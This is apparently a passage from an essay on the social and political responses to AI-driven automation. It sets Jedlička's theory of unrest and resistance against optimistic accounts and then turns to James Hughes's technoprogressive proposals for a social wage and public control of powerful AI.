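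The two sides mainly disagree about whether people will be angry enough to resist while the economy still needs them, which is when they have the most power. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simple model in which machines take over more and more tasks, and wages rise at first, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. If that is right, workers will be doing well during the years when a strike would be most effective, and will have a reason to strike only when it no longer works. Jedlička could fairly reply that people act on what they expect as well as on their current pay. The screenwriters, for example, went on strike before AI had replaced many of them.

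Optimists also reply that societies have absorbed every earlier technology, including the machines that replaced most farm work. Bailey adds that many bioethicists once expected in vitro fertilisation to weaken parents' love for their children, and later studies found the families as well adjusted as any others. But a technology can cause a crisis before society absorbs it, as the Luddites and the Swing rioters found. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, since the people comparing past transitions belong to societies that survived them. Amodei told the reassuring version of this history in 2024, but in 2026 he wrote that he would "bet pretty strongly" against AI following the same pattern, because it is moving faster and affects a much wider range of work.

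A more promising argument is that institutions adapt along the way. Bailey thinks enhancement will come gradually enough for people to correct their mistakes, and Altman expects many small changes to add up to a new social contract over a few decades. Jedlička's own account gives this some support, because pushback from voters is one way institutions adapt. Whether they adapt fast enough depends on how fast the technology develops. A legislature that takes four years to pass a law can cope with embryo selection, whose effects take a generation to appear, but AI models might be superseded several times before it voted.

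Abundance could help too. Suppose an economy produces 100 units of income, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Machines then double the total to 200, but workers' income falls to 40 while owners' rises to 160. Taxing owners 30 units, less than a fifth of their new income, and giving the money to workers would leave workers with 70 and owners with 130. Both groups would have more than before the machines came. In a stagnant economy, one group could gain only at the other's expense.

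This is the best argument for a smooth transition, and it explains why Altman emphasizes growth so much. But the owners would still prefer 160 to 130, so although growth makes the bargain cheaper, it doesn't make anyone agree to it. Growth also doesn't address objections that aren't about money, such as those of the bishops who oppose discarding embryos.

The most serious weakness in Jedlička's account is that it gives no probabilities or dates. He admits this and says social upheavals are notoriously hard to predict, even for the people who take part in them. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly breaks out, that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order, and that a technological singularity could happen anyway, so almost any future would fit his account. Jedlička gives good reasons to add conflict to scenarios that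 lack it, but anyone using his theory to forecast would have to make it more specific, for instance by estimating the chance that the United States or the European Union bans large training runs before 2030.

### Hughes and the politics of sharing

James Hughes, a transhumanist political theorist, took a position between the optimists and their critics. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?*, a talk at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, Hughes (2007) told an audience of enthusiasts that he too believed a good singularity was possible, but that it would take political work. He complained that many of them admitted the technology might kill everyone and still wanted to go at full speed. He thought this came from a religious habit of mind, a belief that a few programmers would build a friendly machine that gave everyone everything they needed.

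Hughes wanted a new bargain over work and income, in which everyone would receive a "social wage" from what the robots produced and so feel they had a stake in automation. Machine minds that could understand and carry out the duties of citizens could own property and vote. People would need a licence for abilities as dangerous as a car, and only accountable governments might be allowed to own the most powerful AI, as with nuclear weapons. He also wanted people to enhance themselves to compete with the machines.

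Others later turned this outlook into a political programme. Wood (2015), in *Four political futures*, contrasts technoprogressives like Hughes with technolibertarians, who want governments to leave inventors and markets alone. Both want the technology, but they disagree about whether politics can improve the result. In 2014, technoprogressives issued a declaration calling for a guaranteed income, healthcare and lifelong education for everyone. Wood also gives technolibertarians a selfish reason to care, because a social collapse could end the research they hope will extend their lives.

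Hughes's programme has problems of its own. A government that alone controlled superhuman machines would be very hard to hold accountable, and Fukuyama's fear of a state that no longer has to tolerate dissent would apply to it even if nobody altered human nature. Giving machine minds the vote would run into Yampolskiy's objection that software can copy itself. A social wage gives workers a reason to accept the robots, but Hughes also needs a reason for the robots' owners to pay it, such as Amodei's warning about the mob.

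He seems to have understood this. In the same talk he said he didn't believe a forecast that automation would put 60% of people out of work by 2030. One of his reasons was that people would be rounding up robots and making them fight each other in arenas long before unemployment got that high.
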